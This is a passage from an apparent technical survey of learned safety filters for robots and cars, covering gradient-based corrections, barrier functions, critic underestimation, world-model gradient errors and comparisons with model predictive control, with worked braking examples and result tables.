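Suppose the prediction is never more than $e$ away from the true risk $R$. In the worst case it is $e$ too high at the proposed action $a$ and $e$ too low at the corrected action $a'$, so

$$R(a)-R(a')\ \ge\ \hat R(a)-\hat R(a')-2e$$

If the critic's error is at most $e$, the true risk is certain to fall only when the predicted drop exceeds $2e$. In the running example of the delivery robot, a gradient step lowers the predicted risk from 0.4 to about 0.3, so the guarantee requires a critic accurate to within 0.05. Chen and Nan's guardrail accepts a correction that lowers the hard risk by as little as 0.0005. A correction that small is certain to help only if the critic's error is below 0.00025, which is implausible for a learned network.

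This is a worst-case condition, and a correction can help without meeting it. Errors that are equal at both actions cancel, so a critic that overstates every risk by 0.2 still points the filter in the right direction. But if the filter compares predicted risk with a fixed threshold, the overall level matters too. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025), which concerns learning from recorded data, draws the same contrast between reward critics, which only have to rank actions correctly, and cost critics, which can lead to an unsafe policy if they read too low. Its method therefore trains several cost critics and adds a multiple of their standard deviation to their average.

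Cost critics tend to underestimate cost. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, compared the critics of two standard training algorithms with the true discounted cost, averaged over 1,000 episodes. The critics consistently underestimated the cost in several environments. This happens because an algorithm that looks for the lowest estimated cost favours actions whose cost the critic happens to underestimate. Suppose two actions both have a true risk of 0.1, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.05 too high or 0.05 too low. The lower of the two estimates is then 0.075 on average. A filter that moves down the critic's gradient selects actions in much the same way, so the predicted risk of the corrected action is probably too low, even if the critic is right on average.

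### Meeting a linearised limit

A filter that solves the linearised problem satisfies its limit on the tangent, while the robot's behaviour depends on the curve. If $M$ bounds the curvature of the constraint function, the curve and the tangent differ by at most

$$\tfrac{M}{2}\lVert a-a^{\text{nom}}\rVert^2$$

The corrected action can therefore miss the limit by at most this amount. If the correction is half as large, the largest possible miss is a quarter as large.

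Designers can add the bound to the limit as a margin. *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (2023) does this for the discrete-time barrier condition, which is generally not linear in the action. The paper linearises the condition so that a quadratic program can include it, then tightens it by an amount based on the largest second derivative over the states the robot could reach within one step. A single margin for all states is simpler but more conservative.

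Shorter control steps also help, though less so when the system is noisy. *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (2026) applies linearised barrier constraints to the process by which a generative model turns noise into a sample. With a time step of $\Delta t$, the error per step is proportional to $\Delta t^2$ if the process is deterministic and to $\Delta t$ if it is random. Because halving the time step doubles the number of steps, the total error over a fixed period shrinks for a deterministic process but may stay the same for a random one.

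### A braking car

None of this ensures that the limit itself is a sensible one. Consider a car that approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second, brakes at up to 8 metres per second squared and chooses an action every 0.1 seconds. It needs $20^2/16=25$ metres to stop. With a gap $d$, a speed $v$ and an acceleration $a$ that is negative for braking, the next state is

$$d'=d-0.1\,v-0.005\,a,\qquad v'=v+0.1\,a$$

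Suppose the filter requires the next gap to be at least 2 metres. The car covers 2 metres per step without braking, so the filter does nothing until the gap is below 4 metres. At 3.9 metres, the next gap would be 1.90 metres without braking and 1.94 metres with full braking, so no action satisfies the rule. If the car brakes fully from there, it hits the obstacle at $\sqrt{400-16\times3.9}$, or about 18.4 metres per second.

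The model is exact and the next gap is linear in the action, so there is no prediction or linearisation error, yet the car still crashes. Full braking reduces the predicted violation from 10 to 6 centimetres, and the filter satisfied its limit at every step until that became impossible.

Now replace the gap with the distance that would remain after full braking:

$$h=d-\frac{v^2}{16}$$

The filter requires $h$ to be non-negative at the next step. At a gap of 26 metres, $h=1$, and the next value is

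$$h'=-1-0.255\,a-0.000625\,a^2$$

Without braking it would be $-1$, so the filter acts with 26 metres still to go. The gradient with respect to the action is $-0.255$, compared with $-0.005$ for the raw gap.

Linearising around zero braking gives $a=-1/0.255$, or about $-3.92$ metres per second squared. The true next value is then $-0.0096$, about 1 centimetre short. This shortfall equals the curvature bound exactly because $h'$ is quadratic in the action. Linearising again around $-3.92$ gives an action of about $-3.96$ and reduces the shortfall to a thousandth of a millimetre. Repeated linearisation is Newton's method, which converges very fast near a solution.

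The car can't regain the missing centimetre. When it brakes fully, the gap and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount in each step, so $h$ stays constant and the car would hit the obstacle at about 0.4 metres per second.

A small margin solves the problem. If the policy never proposes to accelerate, the largest possible correction is 8, so the largest possible miss is $0.000625\times 64=0.04$ metres. The filter can require $h'\ge 0.04$ and brake fully if the linearised problem has no solution within the limits. Either way, $h$ stays non-negative and the car never hits the obstacle.

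### Barriers that the brakes can maintain

Because full braking keeps $h$ constant, some allowed action always satisfies the limit. This makes $h$ a valid barrier function, and the invariance proof for barrier functions applies. The raw gap doesn't guarantee that such an action exists. Gacsi, Kiss and Molnar (2025) warn in *Braking within Barriers* that limited actuators can't necessarily keep a vehicle in the set its designer wants it to stay in.

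*Prediction-Based Control Barrier Functions for Input-Constrained Safety Critical Systems* (2024) offers a general fix by adding a term for the margin the system needs to stop moving towards the boundary. For the car, this term is $-v^2/16$.

Few systems have such a simple formula. Gacsi and colleagues study a car that brakes with its left and right wheels on surfaces with different grip, such as ice and dry asphalt. Full braking on both sides can spin the car, while equal braking forces lengthen the stopping distance. Their filter is designed to stop the car in the shortest distance that keeps its turning rate and sideways slip within bounds. Like model predictive shielding, it simulates a backup controller. The simulated path must stay within the bounds and end in a small set of states where the controller can keep the car. The filter still optimises only the present action, but its constraints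 cover the whole simulated path.

They prove that a suitable action within the actuator limits always exists, and test the controller in a simulation of a four-wheeled car. Their program enforces the constraints only at selected moments along the path, and they acknowledge that this may affect the guarantee. The method also requires the driver's steering angle to change slowly.

*Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) gives sufficient conditions for learned functions, much like those for the state-action barriers of He, Shi and colleagues. An ordinary safety critic with a threshold generally doesn't meet these conditions.

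### Does a threshold of 0.1 cover 100 steps?

Zhang and colleagues use a threshold of $\delta=0.1$ on the safety critic and support it with a proposition. Suppose the policy satisfies $Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)\le\delta$ in every state it visits. If

$$\delta\le\epsilon\,\gamma^{T}$$

then the expected cost at each step within a span of $T$ steps is at most $\epsilon$. The proof is by contradiction. An expected cost above $\epsilon$ at some earlier step $T'<T$ would contribute more than $\epsilon\gamma^{T'}$ to the total, which is already more than $\delta$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a cost of 0 or 1, they say that $\delta=0.1$ corresponds to a safe span of at least 100 steps.

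That is correct if nothing is random. A collision at step 100 would then have a cost of exactly 1 and contribute $0.99^{100}\approx0.37$, well above the threshold of 0.1. The span extends to 229 steps, since $0.99^{229}$ is still slightly above the threshold.

With randomness, the proposition guarantees much less. Over 100 steps, $\epsilon$ is $0.1/0.37$, so the chance of a collision could be as high as 27 per cent. Reducing this bound to 1 per cent would require a threshold of about 0.0037. Meeting the threshold in every state also does not keep the robot safe indefinitely. A policy with a 0.1 per cent chance of a violation at every step has an expected discounted cost of $0.001/(1-0.99)=0.1$. It always meets the threshold, but it commits a violation once every 1,000 steps on average, or every 100 seconds for the car.

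Keeping predicted risk below the threshold at one step doesn't guarantee that it stays below at the next. If nothing is random and the current step has no cost, the Bellman equation with a discount factor of 0.99 makes the next state's predicted risk under the same policy equal to the current risk divided by 0.99. A risk of 0.1 becomes 0.101, and the filter then has to find a lower-risk action, which may not exist.

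The proposition also assumes an exact critic for the policy the robot executes. USL's critic is a learned approximation, and the underestimation Gao and colleagues measured would make the threshold too permissive. The critic also evaluates the uncorrected policy, although the robot executes corrected actions.

This second mismatch doesn't reduce safety if the critic is otherwise exact and the filter never chooses an action with a higher $Q_c^{\pi}$ than the policy's own. Taking the filter's action now and following the uncorrected policy afterwards can't raise the expected cost. The same argument applies at every later step, so the filtered policy is at least as safe as the critic predicts. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) proves a theorem of this kind for language models. Its filter rejects a possible next token (a word or part of a word) if the unfiltered model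 would be too unlikely to continue safely from there.

But the mismatch can make the filter far too cautious. Suppose the car's policy never brakes. From 26 metres it collides after 13 steps, so the exact predicted risk is $0.99^{13}\approx0.88$. One step of full braking delays the collision by about a step and lowers the risk only to 0.87. No single action can bring the risk below 0.1 unless the collision is about 230 steps, or about 460 metres, away, even though the car needs only 25 metres to stop.

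Zhang and colleagues argue that a long span doesn't cause excessive caution. They write that if a racing car can avoid an obstacle from 20 steps away, looking further ahead won't change its best actions. This is true of a critic for a policy that will brake in time, but if the critic was trained on a careless policy, the same example shows that a long span does cause excessive caution.

The experiments support the threshold $\delta=0.1$ better than the proposition does. On the cart-pole task, raising $\delta$ from 0.1 to 1 hardly changed the learning curves, but the policy no longer reached zero violations. So 0.1 seems to be a good setting for these tasks, even if it doesn't guarantee 100 safe steps.

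### Where the correction fails

Gradient steps can stall near a local minimum where the predicted risk is still above the threshold. With $\eta=1/L$, the descent lemma guarantees only that each step lowers the predicted risk by at least $\lVert\nabla\hat R\rVert^2/(2L)$. Since the risk can't be negative, the smallest squared gradient norm over $K$ steps is at most $2L\hat R(a^{\text{nom}})/K$. The gradient must therefore become small eventually, whether or not the risk has fallen below the threshold.

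If a pallet is directly ahead of the delivery robot, turning left and turning right may lower the risk equally. The steering gradient is then zero at the most dangerous heading, so the filter doesn't turn the robot. If the robot is already turning slightly left, the filter turns it further left, even if a wall blocks that side and the floor on the right is clear.

**Vanishing gradients.** When the function is nearly flat, the two main kinds of correction fail in opposite ways: a gradient step brakes too little, and the linearised formula brakes too much. When the car is 3.9 metres from the obstacle, the gradient of the raw gap is 0.005. A gradient step with $\eta=1$ therefore brakes at a negligible 0.005 metres per second squared. The linearised formula divides the missing 0.1 metres by the gradient and gives 20 metres per second squared, two and a half times what the brakes can deliver.

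*Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2024) analyses a related problem with barrier filters. Where the action has little effect on the barrier function, the filter barely restricts the action, which may then do damage before the next control step. Suppose an object must stay between $-1$ and $1$, its action is its velocity, and the barrier function is $h=1-x^2$. At the centre, the slope of $h$ is zero, so the continuous-time constraint allows any velocity. At a velocity of 20, the object reaches position 2 in a tenth of a second. The continuous-time proof is still valid, but it assumes that the filter can react at every instant.

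**Conflicting constraints.** Suppose the obstacle ahead requires the car to brake at 3.96 metres per second squared or more, while a lorry close behind makes anything above 3 unsafe. No action satisfies both constraints, so the quadratic program has no solution. For linear systems, Mousavi and colleagues can determine whether any other value of the barrier gain $k$ would resolve such a conflict.

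A filter that takes gradient steps on the sum of several risks always returns an action, but the correction can raise one risk while lowering another, and the sum does not show this. For example, if the gradients of two risks with respect to steering and acceleration are $(4,1)$ and $(-1,1)$, their sum is $(3,2)$, and a small step against it lowers the first risk but raises the second. Reducing acceleration without changing the steering would lower both.

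### Average and worst-case risk

A safety critic normally predicts an average, which can hide a rare disaster. Suppose the road is icy on one approach in a hundred, and ice halves the available braking to 4 metres per second squared. On a dry road, the car can only just stop from a gap of 25 metres. On ice, it hits the obstacle at about 14 metres per second. The average risk of waiting until the gap is 25 metres is only 0.01, so a filter with a threshold of 0.1 would allow it. A filter designed for the worst case would use $h=d-v^2/8$ and intervene at 50 metres, even on dry roads.

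A compromise is to limit the CVaR of the cost, which is its average over the worst outcomes. If a crash costs 1 and anything else costs 0, a 1 per cent chance of a crash gives an average cost of 0.1 over the worst tenth of outcomes. A threshold of 0.1 on this average therefore allows a 1 per cent chance of a crash, while the same threshold on the average over all outcomes allows 10 per cent. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) trains a critic to predict the whole distribution of future cost so that it can compute such averages. The method uses noisy weight updates for its reward critics. When it used them for the cost critic as well, the estimates became inaccurate and violations followed.

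Another approach adjusts the filter's threshold while the robot is running. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) guarantees that, in the long run, its bound on the next safety value is wrong in at most a chosen share of steps. With a share of 1 per cent and ten decisions per second, that could mean one error every ten seconds on average. The robot may still recover from an error without crashing, but the guarantee doesn't rule out an error at any particular step, including one where recovery is impossible.

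### An emergency-braking test

Training a policy under safety constraints doesn't remove these problems. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) tested five constrained training methods on a car braking for a stationary obstacle. The task was deterministic, the state was the gap $d$ and the speed $v$, and the action was the braking force. In the paper's model, the next gap is $d-v\,\Delta t$, which doesn't depend on the action, so a filter that linearised the next gap would have a gradient of zero.

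The researchers calculated the true stopping boundary and the lowest possible cost, where cost combined braking effort, jerkiness and speed. After 1,600 updates, they ran each policy without a safety filter from the same 15 starting states.

| Method | Stopped in time from all 15 states | Average cost above the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Cone-Constrained Policy Optimization (CCPO), their own method | Yes | 1.05% |
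| Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) | Yes | 39.44% |
| PPO-Lagrangian, P3O and CUP | No, each failed from at least one | |

PPO-Lagrangian, P3O and CUP all limit the expected cost, so a policy can meet the limit and still crash from one starting state if it is safe enough from the others. Fifteen states are a small sample, but the failures are informative because the problem is simple. A filter using $h$ with this car's braking limit would have stopped the car from every state where stopping was still possible.

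CCPO learns a different measure of risk, which equals $\gamma^{N}$ for a deterministic policy and a yes-or-no violation, where $N$ is the number of steps until the first violation. Its exact value is zero only if the policy never breaks the limit, so the states with value zero form an invariant set. Any positive threshold covers only a finite number of steps, such as 229 for a threshold of 0.1. The learned value is never exactly zero, so Hao and colleagues had to use a small positive threshold to draw the boundary. The resulting boundary closely followed the true stopping boundary except in regions the policy had seldom explored.

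The CCPO paper also applies the descent lemma to the policy's weights. When the gradients for reward and safety conflict, CCPO removes the part of each that opposes the other. With exact gradients and a small enough step, the update then raises the expected reward and lowers the average risk, though not to zero. On four harder simulated tasks, CCPO's average violation rate ranged from 0.30 to 4.91 per cent, compared with 4.79 to 50.17 per cent for CPO.

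Some theory supports correcting such policies afterwards. *RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) notes that even the best policy under a penalty for violations may violate constraints. The paper shows that, if the penalty is large enough and a safe policy exists, some actions near the policy's own satisfy the constraints and still make progress on the task. It uses this result to justify combining the trained networks with MPC, which enforces the constraints explicitly. The result doesn't imply that a single gradient step would find one of these actions.

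## Whether the learned model and its gradients can be trusted

A learned filter has the least data about the situations where it has to act, because competent policies rarely come close to a collision and a working filter makes near misses even rarer. A filter can also fail in surroundings it wasn't trained on. With its filter, ConBaT never crashed on its training track but crashed in most runs on one of two new tracks.

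Optimisation adds the same kind of underestimation that Gao and colleagues measured in cost critics, and the underestimation grows with the number of actions compared. Suppose every action has a true risk of 0.3, and the network's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. The lowest of 100 predictions is then about 0.17 on average, and the lowest of 10,000 is about 0.11. The longer search appears to find a safer action, but the true risk is still 0.3. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) points out that this can happen with any optimiser that concentrates on actions that the model's errors make look better than they are.

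### Three kinds of error

A dynamics model can predict the wrong state even when its validation error looks normal. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, traced such an error to the public training data for Wall, a simulated navigation task. The agent moved two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the stored positions. A world model trained on this data predicted that actions would move the agent half as far as they did. A safety filter that relied on a model with the same fault would correct the policy's actions far too late.

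An accurately predicted state can also be given the wrong score. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, studied a world model for navigating between two rooms. Even 75 steps ahead, its prediction error was less than a fifth of the error from assuming that nothing would change. The planner still failed to reach most distant goals, because it measured distance in the model's internal representation. Beyond about 120 units, the measured distance fell as the agent moved further from the goal. Replacing only the distance measure raised the share of distant goals reached from 26 to 98 per cent.

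The third kind of error is a nearly correct risk with a wrong gradient. Suppose the true risk of an acceleration $a$ is $R(a)=0.4+0.3\,(a-0.5)$, and the network has learned

$$\hat R(a)=R(a)-0.01\,\sin\big(100\,(a-0.5)\big)$$

The prediction is never off by more than 0.01, and at the proposed acceleration of 0.5 it is exactly right. But its slope there is $0.3-0.01\times100=-0.7$, while the true slope is $0.3$. A gradient step with $\eta=1$ therefore raises the acceleration to 1.2 and the true risk to 0.61. A smaller step with $\eta=0.01$ still moves in the wrong direction, lowering the predicted risk to 0.396 but raising the true risk to 0.402.

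A filter that compares widely separated actions would not have this problem. Coasting has a true risk of 0.25, and errors of 0.01 can't raise its predicted risk above that of the proposed action. So a network that is useless for gradient steps can still be accurate enough for a sampling method.

Standard training does little to prevent such ripples, because it penalises errors in the prediction but not in its slope. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) points out that training rewards accurate predictions of recorded futures, while a planner has to compare actions that mostly were never taken. According to *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026), the loss from planning with a learned model depends on the largest gap between predicted and true cost among the plans considered, not the average error.

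### Contact, sharp classifiers and long rollouts

Physical contact produces bad gradients even in an accurate model. Until a robot arm touches a glass, small changes to its action have no effect on the glass, so the gradient is zero. At the moment of contact, velocities jump. A smooth network approximates the jump with a steep slope, whose position and steepness depend on which contacts the training data includes.

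A classifier that separates safe from unsafe states has a similar defect. Let $d$ be the predicted clearance in metres, negative if the robot would overlap an obstacle, and suppose the classifier's collision probability is

$$p(d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{50d}}$$

The slope of the predicted risk is 12.5 per metre at the obstacle's edge, but only about 0.002 per metre at 20 centimetres to either side. A gradient step therefore hardly changes an action to which the classifier gives a collision probability near 1. LatentCBF uses a gradient penalty to smooth out such abrupt changes in predicted risk.

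Looking several steps ahead adds accumulated error. If each prediction adds an error of at most $\epsilon$, and the dynamics multiply existing errors by at most $L$ per step, then the error after $k$ steps is at most

$$\epsilon\,(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{k-1})$$

With $\epsilon$ at 1 centimetre and $L=0.9$, the bound is 6.5 centimetres after ten steps and never exceeds 10 centimetres. With $L=1.2$, the bound is 26 centimetres after ten steps and 1.9 metres after twenty. Errors also accumulate in the gradient, because it is a product of one Jacobian per step. If each of ten factors is 5 per cent too large, the product is 63 per cent too large.

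A longer rollout also relies on the model's gradients with respect to the state, which a one-step correction doesn't need. Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, found that these state gradients are brittle in models that work from images. Even far from the goal, a tiny change to the state along the gradient could make the model predict that the next step would reach the goal. Action gradients were less brittle. On a task in which an agent pushes an object into place, blocking the state gradients in their planner raised its success rate from 46.6 to 59.0 per cent.

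Psenka and colleagues also tested ordinary gradient descent on longer plans. Its success rate fell from 51.0 per cent for 40 steps to 6.4 per cent for 80, while a sampling method's rate fell even further, from 61.4 to 2.8 per cent. They measured success inside the learned model, so these failures come from the difficulty of the search. Any mismatch between the model and reality could cause more.

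### When more searching makes the plan worse

*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* measures the mismatch between predicted and actual outcomes by executing the optimised actions in a simulator. In a maze task, gradient descent steadily reduced the predicted distance to the goal but not the actual distance. With the cross-entropy method (CEM), which samples action sequences, keeps the best and samples again around them, the predicted and actual distances nearly matched.

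The paper tests two remedies. The first executes the planner's actions in the simulator and retrains the model on the outcomes. The second, adversarial training, needs no simulator. It changes recorded states and actions slightly in the direction that most increases the model's prediction error, then trains the model on the altered examples. The table shows success rates in per cent when the planner replans during execution.

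| Task | Gradient descent | With added simulator data | With adversarial training | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| PushT | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| Reacher | 42 | not tested | 76 | 66 |

Adding data from the planner's own mistakes helped on only one of three tasks. Adversarial training helped on all four tasks tested, and plots for PushT show that it made the predicted cost vary more smoothly with the actions. These results suggest that much of the trouble came from the gradients rather than from missing data.

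Planning by sampling can fail this way too. Tian and colleagues executed CEM's plan after every round of its search. On the Wall task, the share of plans that reached the goal peaked at 56 per cent after 11 rounds and dropped to 39 per cent after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling. After 60 rounds, 28 per cent of plans reached the goal. They tested thirteen combinations of world model, task and sampling planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 per cent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, the share was at most 8 per cent.

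These results are compatible with what Tian and colleagues found in the maze, where the gap for CEM was small and CEM lost none of its solved problems. The severe losses on Wall came largely from the mislabelled positions. With corrected labels and retraining, CEM succeeded in 82 per cent of cases, up from 39 per cent.

More worrying for filters, the model's predicted cost on Wall was barely better than chance at separating plans that still worked from plans that had stopped working. Restricting actions to the range in the training data removed only some of the failures. Checking a corrected action with the same network that produced the correction may therefore provide little information.

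None of these experiments measured collisions. The planners also searched for entire routes, whereas a filter makes a small change to one proposed action. The early rounds of CEM's search did improve its plans. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against long, unrestricted optimisation through a learned model, but weaker evidence against taking a few gradient steps and stopping at a threshold.

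### Planning for the worst plausible model

A common precaution is to train several networks and distrust actions on which they disagree. The quadruped filter of Ju, Peters and Arenz does this with five critics. Tian and colleagues tried it on Wall with five predictors, and penalising disagreement raised the final plan's success rate from 39 to 61 per cent. Their own method, which infers the actions from the predicted states and penalises any mismatch with the planned actions, reached 76 per cent. The ensemble probably helped less because all its networks learned from the same mislabelled data.

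Curi, Lederer and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters*, turn pessimism into a guarantee. They consider every model $f$ that satisfies

$$|f(s,a)-\mu(s,a)|\le\beta\,\sigma(s,a)$$

where $\mu$ is the average prediction, $\sigma$ the estimated uncertainty and $\beta$ a scaling factor. The filter chooses the action closest to the policy's proposal for which a backup policy would keep the expected future cost below a threshold, even under the worst model in this set. If the average prediction leaves the robot 1 metre from a wall, with $\sigma=0.1$ and $\beta=2$, the filter has to allow for a gap of 0.8 metres.

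The guarantee covers a finite number of steps and holds with high probability, but it assumes that the true dynamics lie within the band for all states and actions at once. Curi and colleagues don't prove this for a neural network. In unfamiliar states, the band protects the filter only if $\sigma$ grows at least as fast as the model's error. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) also uses a set of models consistent with the data to keep a robot safe while it learns.

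### Staying where the model is reliable

Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, train a filter to avoid uncertainty as well as failure. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, repeats three steps:

1. Train an ensemble of dynamics models on the data collected so far. Count a state and action as certain if the uncertainty about the next state that comes from disagreement between the networks is below a threshold.
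2. Train the filter entirely on simulated runs of this model. It earns a reward of 1 for each step in which the robot is safe and the model certain. When either condition fails, it receives a penalty of $1/(1-\gamma)$ and the run ends.
3. Train the task policy with the filter in place, and add the new experience to the data. This enlarges the certain region, so the next filter can be less restrictive.

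At run time the filter follows no gradient. A network outputs a vector $u$ of length less than 1, which defines the allowed half of the action space:

$$w^{\top}a\ge b,\qquad w=\frac{u}{\lVert u\rVert},\qquad b=(2\lVert u\rVert-1)\,\lVert w\rVert_1$$

The robot executes the allowed action closest to the policy's proposal. For a single action between $-1$ (full braking) and 1, $u=-0.25$ limits the action to at most 0.5, and $u=-0.9$ limits it to at most $-0.8$, which means at least 80 per cent braking. Training also penalises the length of $u$, which discourages unnecessary restrictions.

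With this reward, the filter's value gives a lower bound on the expected time to failure, where "failure" includes entering an uncertain region. A run that fails after $T$ steps has a value of $(1-2\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$. If $\gamma=0.99$ and the value is exact, a value of 90 therefore implies an expected time to failure of at least 298 steps.

Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR in simulation on CartPole, where a cart must reach a goal at the edge of its permitted range while balancing a pole, and on Walker, a two-legged robot with 17 state variables. Excluding the initial dataset, Dyna-SAuR had at most a hundredth as many failures during training as an earlier learned filter, a model-based method without a filter, or PPO-Lagrangian. On CartPole, it failed at most once in each of ten training runs. The model-based method without a filter earned higher rewards on both tasks.

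Low disagreement does not bound the model's error, and Eisele and colleagues don't prove that it implies accurate predictions. They state that safety carries over to the real system only as far as the model is accurate throughout the certain region, which they check by experiment. The filter handles unfamiliar states by keeping the robot out of them, so it offers no assurance if a push puts the robot in one. On Walker, the certain region grew less than on CartPole, and the rewards soon levelled off. Eisele and colleagues list exploration in systems with many dimensions as a limitation.

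### Moving whole sets of possible states

Selim, Alanwar and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis*, also use gradient steps, but on sets of states instead of a single prediction. For each step of a plan, their filter computes a region that should contain every state the robot might reach. The filter starts with a linear prediction fitted to recorded data, then enlarges the region to account for noise, fitting errors and gaps between the recorded points. The enlargement for gaps is $L_i\delta_i/2$ in each dimension, where $L_i$ bounds how fast the dynamics change and $\delta_i$ is the greatest distance to a recorded point.

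The filter then calculates a number $v$, the factor by which it would have to scale both the region and an obstacle for them to touch. They overlap if $v\le 1$. The filter adjusts the actions along the gradient of $v$ to move the region away from the obstacle. If the final plan fails another collision check or doesn't end with the robot at a standstill, the robot continues its previous safe plan. Because of this check, a wrong gradient can make the search fail but can't make the filter accept a plan whose regions overlap an obstacle.

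Selim and colleagues prove that the robot stays safe at every step if the noise is bounded, the robot can brake to a stop, it perceives static obstacles perfectly, and the recorded data represent its behaviour. The proof holds even if the neural networks that propose plans are inaccurate. In four simulated settings, robots with the filter never collided, while unfiltered policies had collision rates between 11 and 63 per cent.

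The proof also needs valid values of $L_i$ and $\delta_i$, which the team estimates from only 500 recorded steps per robot and then assumes to be correct. The simplest robot, a point moving in a plane, has two velocity and two acceleration components. If the 500 records formed an even grid over these four dimensions, the grid would have fewer than five values along each dimension. If a robot enters a region far from any record, or its dynamics change, the computed sets may no longer contain the true state.

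### Measuring the error and checking several steps

Ambadkar, Chudiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adaptive Multi-Step Predictive Shielding*, propose a method called RAMPS that scales to systems with hundreds of state variables. It learns an affine model, which is linear apart from a constant:

$$z_{t+1}=Az_t+Ba_t+c$$

Here $z$ is either the state itself or a Koopman representation, a learned set of variables in which the motion is closer to linear. After training, the team measures the worst one-step error $\epsilon$ on data held out from training. For a limit of the form $p^{\top}z+q\le 0$, the filter reserves a margin at step $j$ of

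$$E_j=\epsilon\sum_{k=0}^{j-1}\lVert p^{\top}A^k\rVert_1$$

In one dimension, with $A=1.1$, $p=1$ and an error of 1 centimetre, the margin is 1 centimetre after one step and 16 centimetres after ten. A quadratic program finds the smallest change to the policy's action that permits a plan within the limits tightened by this margin. The filter searches for the longest horizon for which the program has a solution, and switches to a backup policy if no horizon has one.

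*Robust Adaptive Multi-Step Predictive Shielding (Student Abstract)* (2026) reports total safety violations during training on three simulated robots. The second column shows the best of three methods that constrain learning without a shield.

| Robot | Best constrained method | RAMPS, linear model | RAMPS, Koopman model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 620 | 193 | 172 |
| Cheetah | 122 | 7 | 26 |
| Ant | 1,221 | 162 | 111 |

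The reductions are large, but the remaining violations show that the guarantee didn't cover all of training. The robot is guaranteed to stay within its limits over the horizon if no error exceeds $\epsilon$. But $\epsilon$ is the largest error among 1,000 held-out examples, and later errors can be larger. Even if new data come from the same distribution, the next error has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding $\epsilon$, which amounts to roughly once in a 1,000-step run. The distribution also keeps changing as the policy learns. Ambadkar and colleagues periodically retrain the model and measure $\epsilon$ again, but until they do, a robot that reaches states it hasn't visited before depends on the old bound.

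Checking several time steps appears to matter for legged robots. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, combined a linear Koopman model with a one-step barrier on velocity. Violations fell in only some of their locomotion tasks. They attribute this to limits in both the linear model and the one-step barrier, and recommend extending the method to several steps.

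### Models that are linear in the action

A model can be nonlinear in the state and still linear in the action, as the network of Dalal and colleagues is. Linearity in the action rules out the ripple in the earlier example. If true and predicted risk are both straight-line functions of an action between $-1$ and 1, and the prediction is never off by more than 0.01, then its slope is also off by at most 0.01.

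Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*, use such a model. It corrects a rough physical model with a weighted sum of random sine and cosine functions of the state, each multiplied by a component of the action or by 1. Fitting the weights requires only linear regression. The filter enforces the discrete-time barrier condition with an added margin $S$:

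$$h(s_{t+1})\ge\alpha\,h(s_t)+S$$

where $\alpha$ is again the fraction of $h$ that must remain after each step. Adaptive conformal prediction adjusts $S$ during the run to keep the share of prediction errors larger than $S$ near a target, here 2 per cent.

In 100 simulated experiments per system with the margin, the cart-pole stayed safe throughout training in all 100 and the quadrotor in 98. Without the margin, the cart-pole stayed safe in 19 and the quadrotor in none. But the violations that the margin prevented were small. On the cart-pole, the lowest value of $h$ without the margin averaged $-0.013$, which for a cart at rest means 1.6 centimetres beyond the 2.5-metre limit.

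Zhou and colleagues present a theorem that the barrier condition holds with at least 98 per cent probability at each step. The proof relies on a property of ordinary conformal prediction, which requires new data to resemble the calibration data. They note that a robot that keeps learning easily breaks this requirement. The adaptive version of conformal prediction controls only the long-run error rate. In unfamiliar conditions it widens the margin only after the model has made errors, so it may react too late to prevent the first collision.

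## Speed, smoothness and safety compared with model predictive control

A filter that corrects one action and one that plans with MPC can use the same learned dynamics model, so model errors alone aren't a reason to choose one over the other. They differ in how much they compute before each action, what engineers have to supply, how they fail and what anyone can prove about them.

| | One-step gradient filter | MPC filter |
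|---|---|---|
| Computation per control cycle | One to about twenty gradients of a network | An optimisation over every action in the horizon |
| Needed beforehand | A trained critic, or a dynamics model with a smooth cost, and usually recorded failures | A dynamics model, a bound on its error, explicit limits and a terminal set |
| Typical failure | Executes an action that is still unsafe | Finds no plan, or holds the robot back when a safe route exists |
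| Strongest usual proof | Predicted risk falls if the step is small enough | All limits hold at every step if a first plan exists and the model error stays within its bound |

An MPC solver reports when it has found no plan, so the robot can switch to a backup controller. A gradient filter needs a separate test to provide such a warning.

### Time per decision

Speed is the usual argument for correcting a single action. The Unrolling Safety Layer took 2.5 milliseconds per action with up to twenty gradient steps, while MPC's computation time grows with the horizon. In *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026), nonlinear MPC for a robot arm took 5.7 milliseconds per decision with a horizon of 5 steps and 39 milliseconds with 60. A network that proposes a whole plan and a filter that tests it together took 0.25 to 0.69 milliseconds over the same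 range of horizons.

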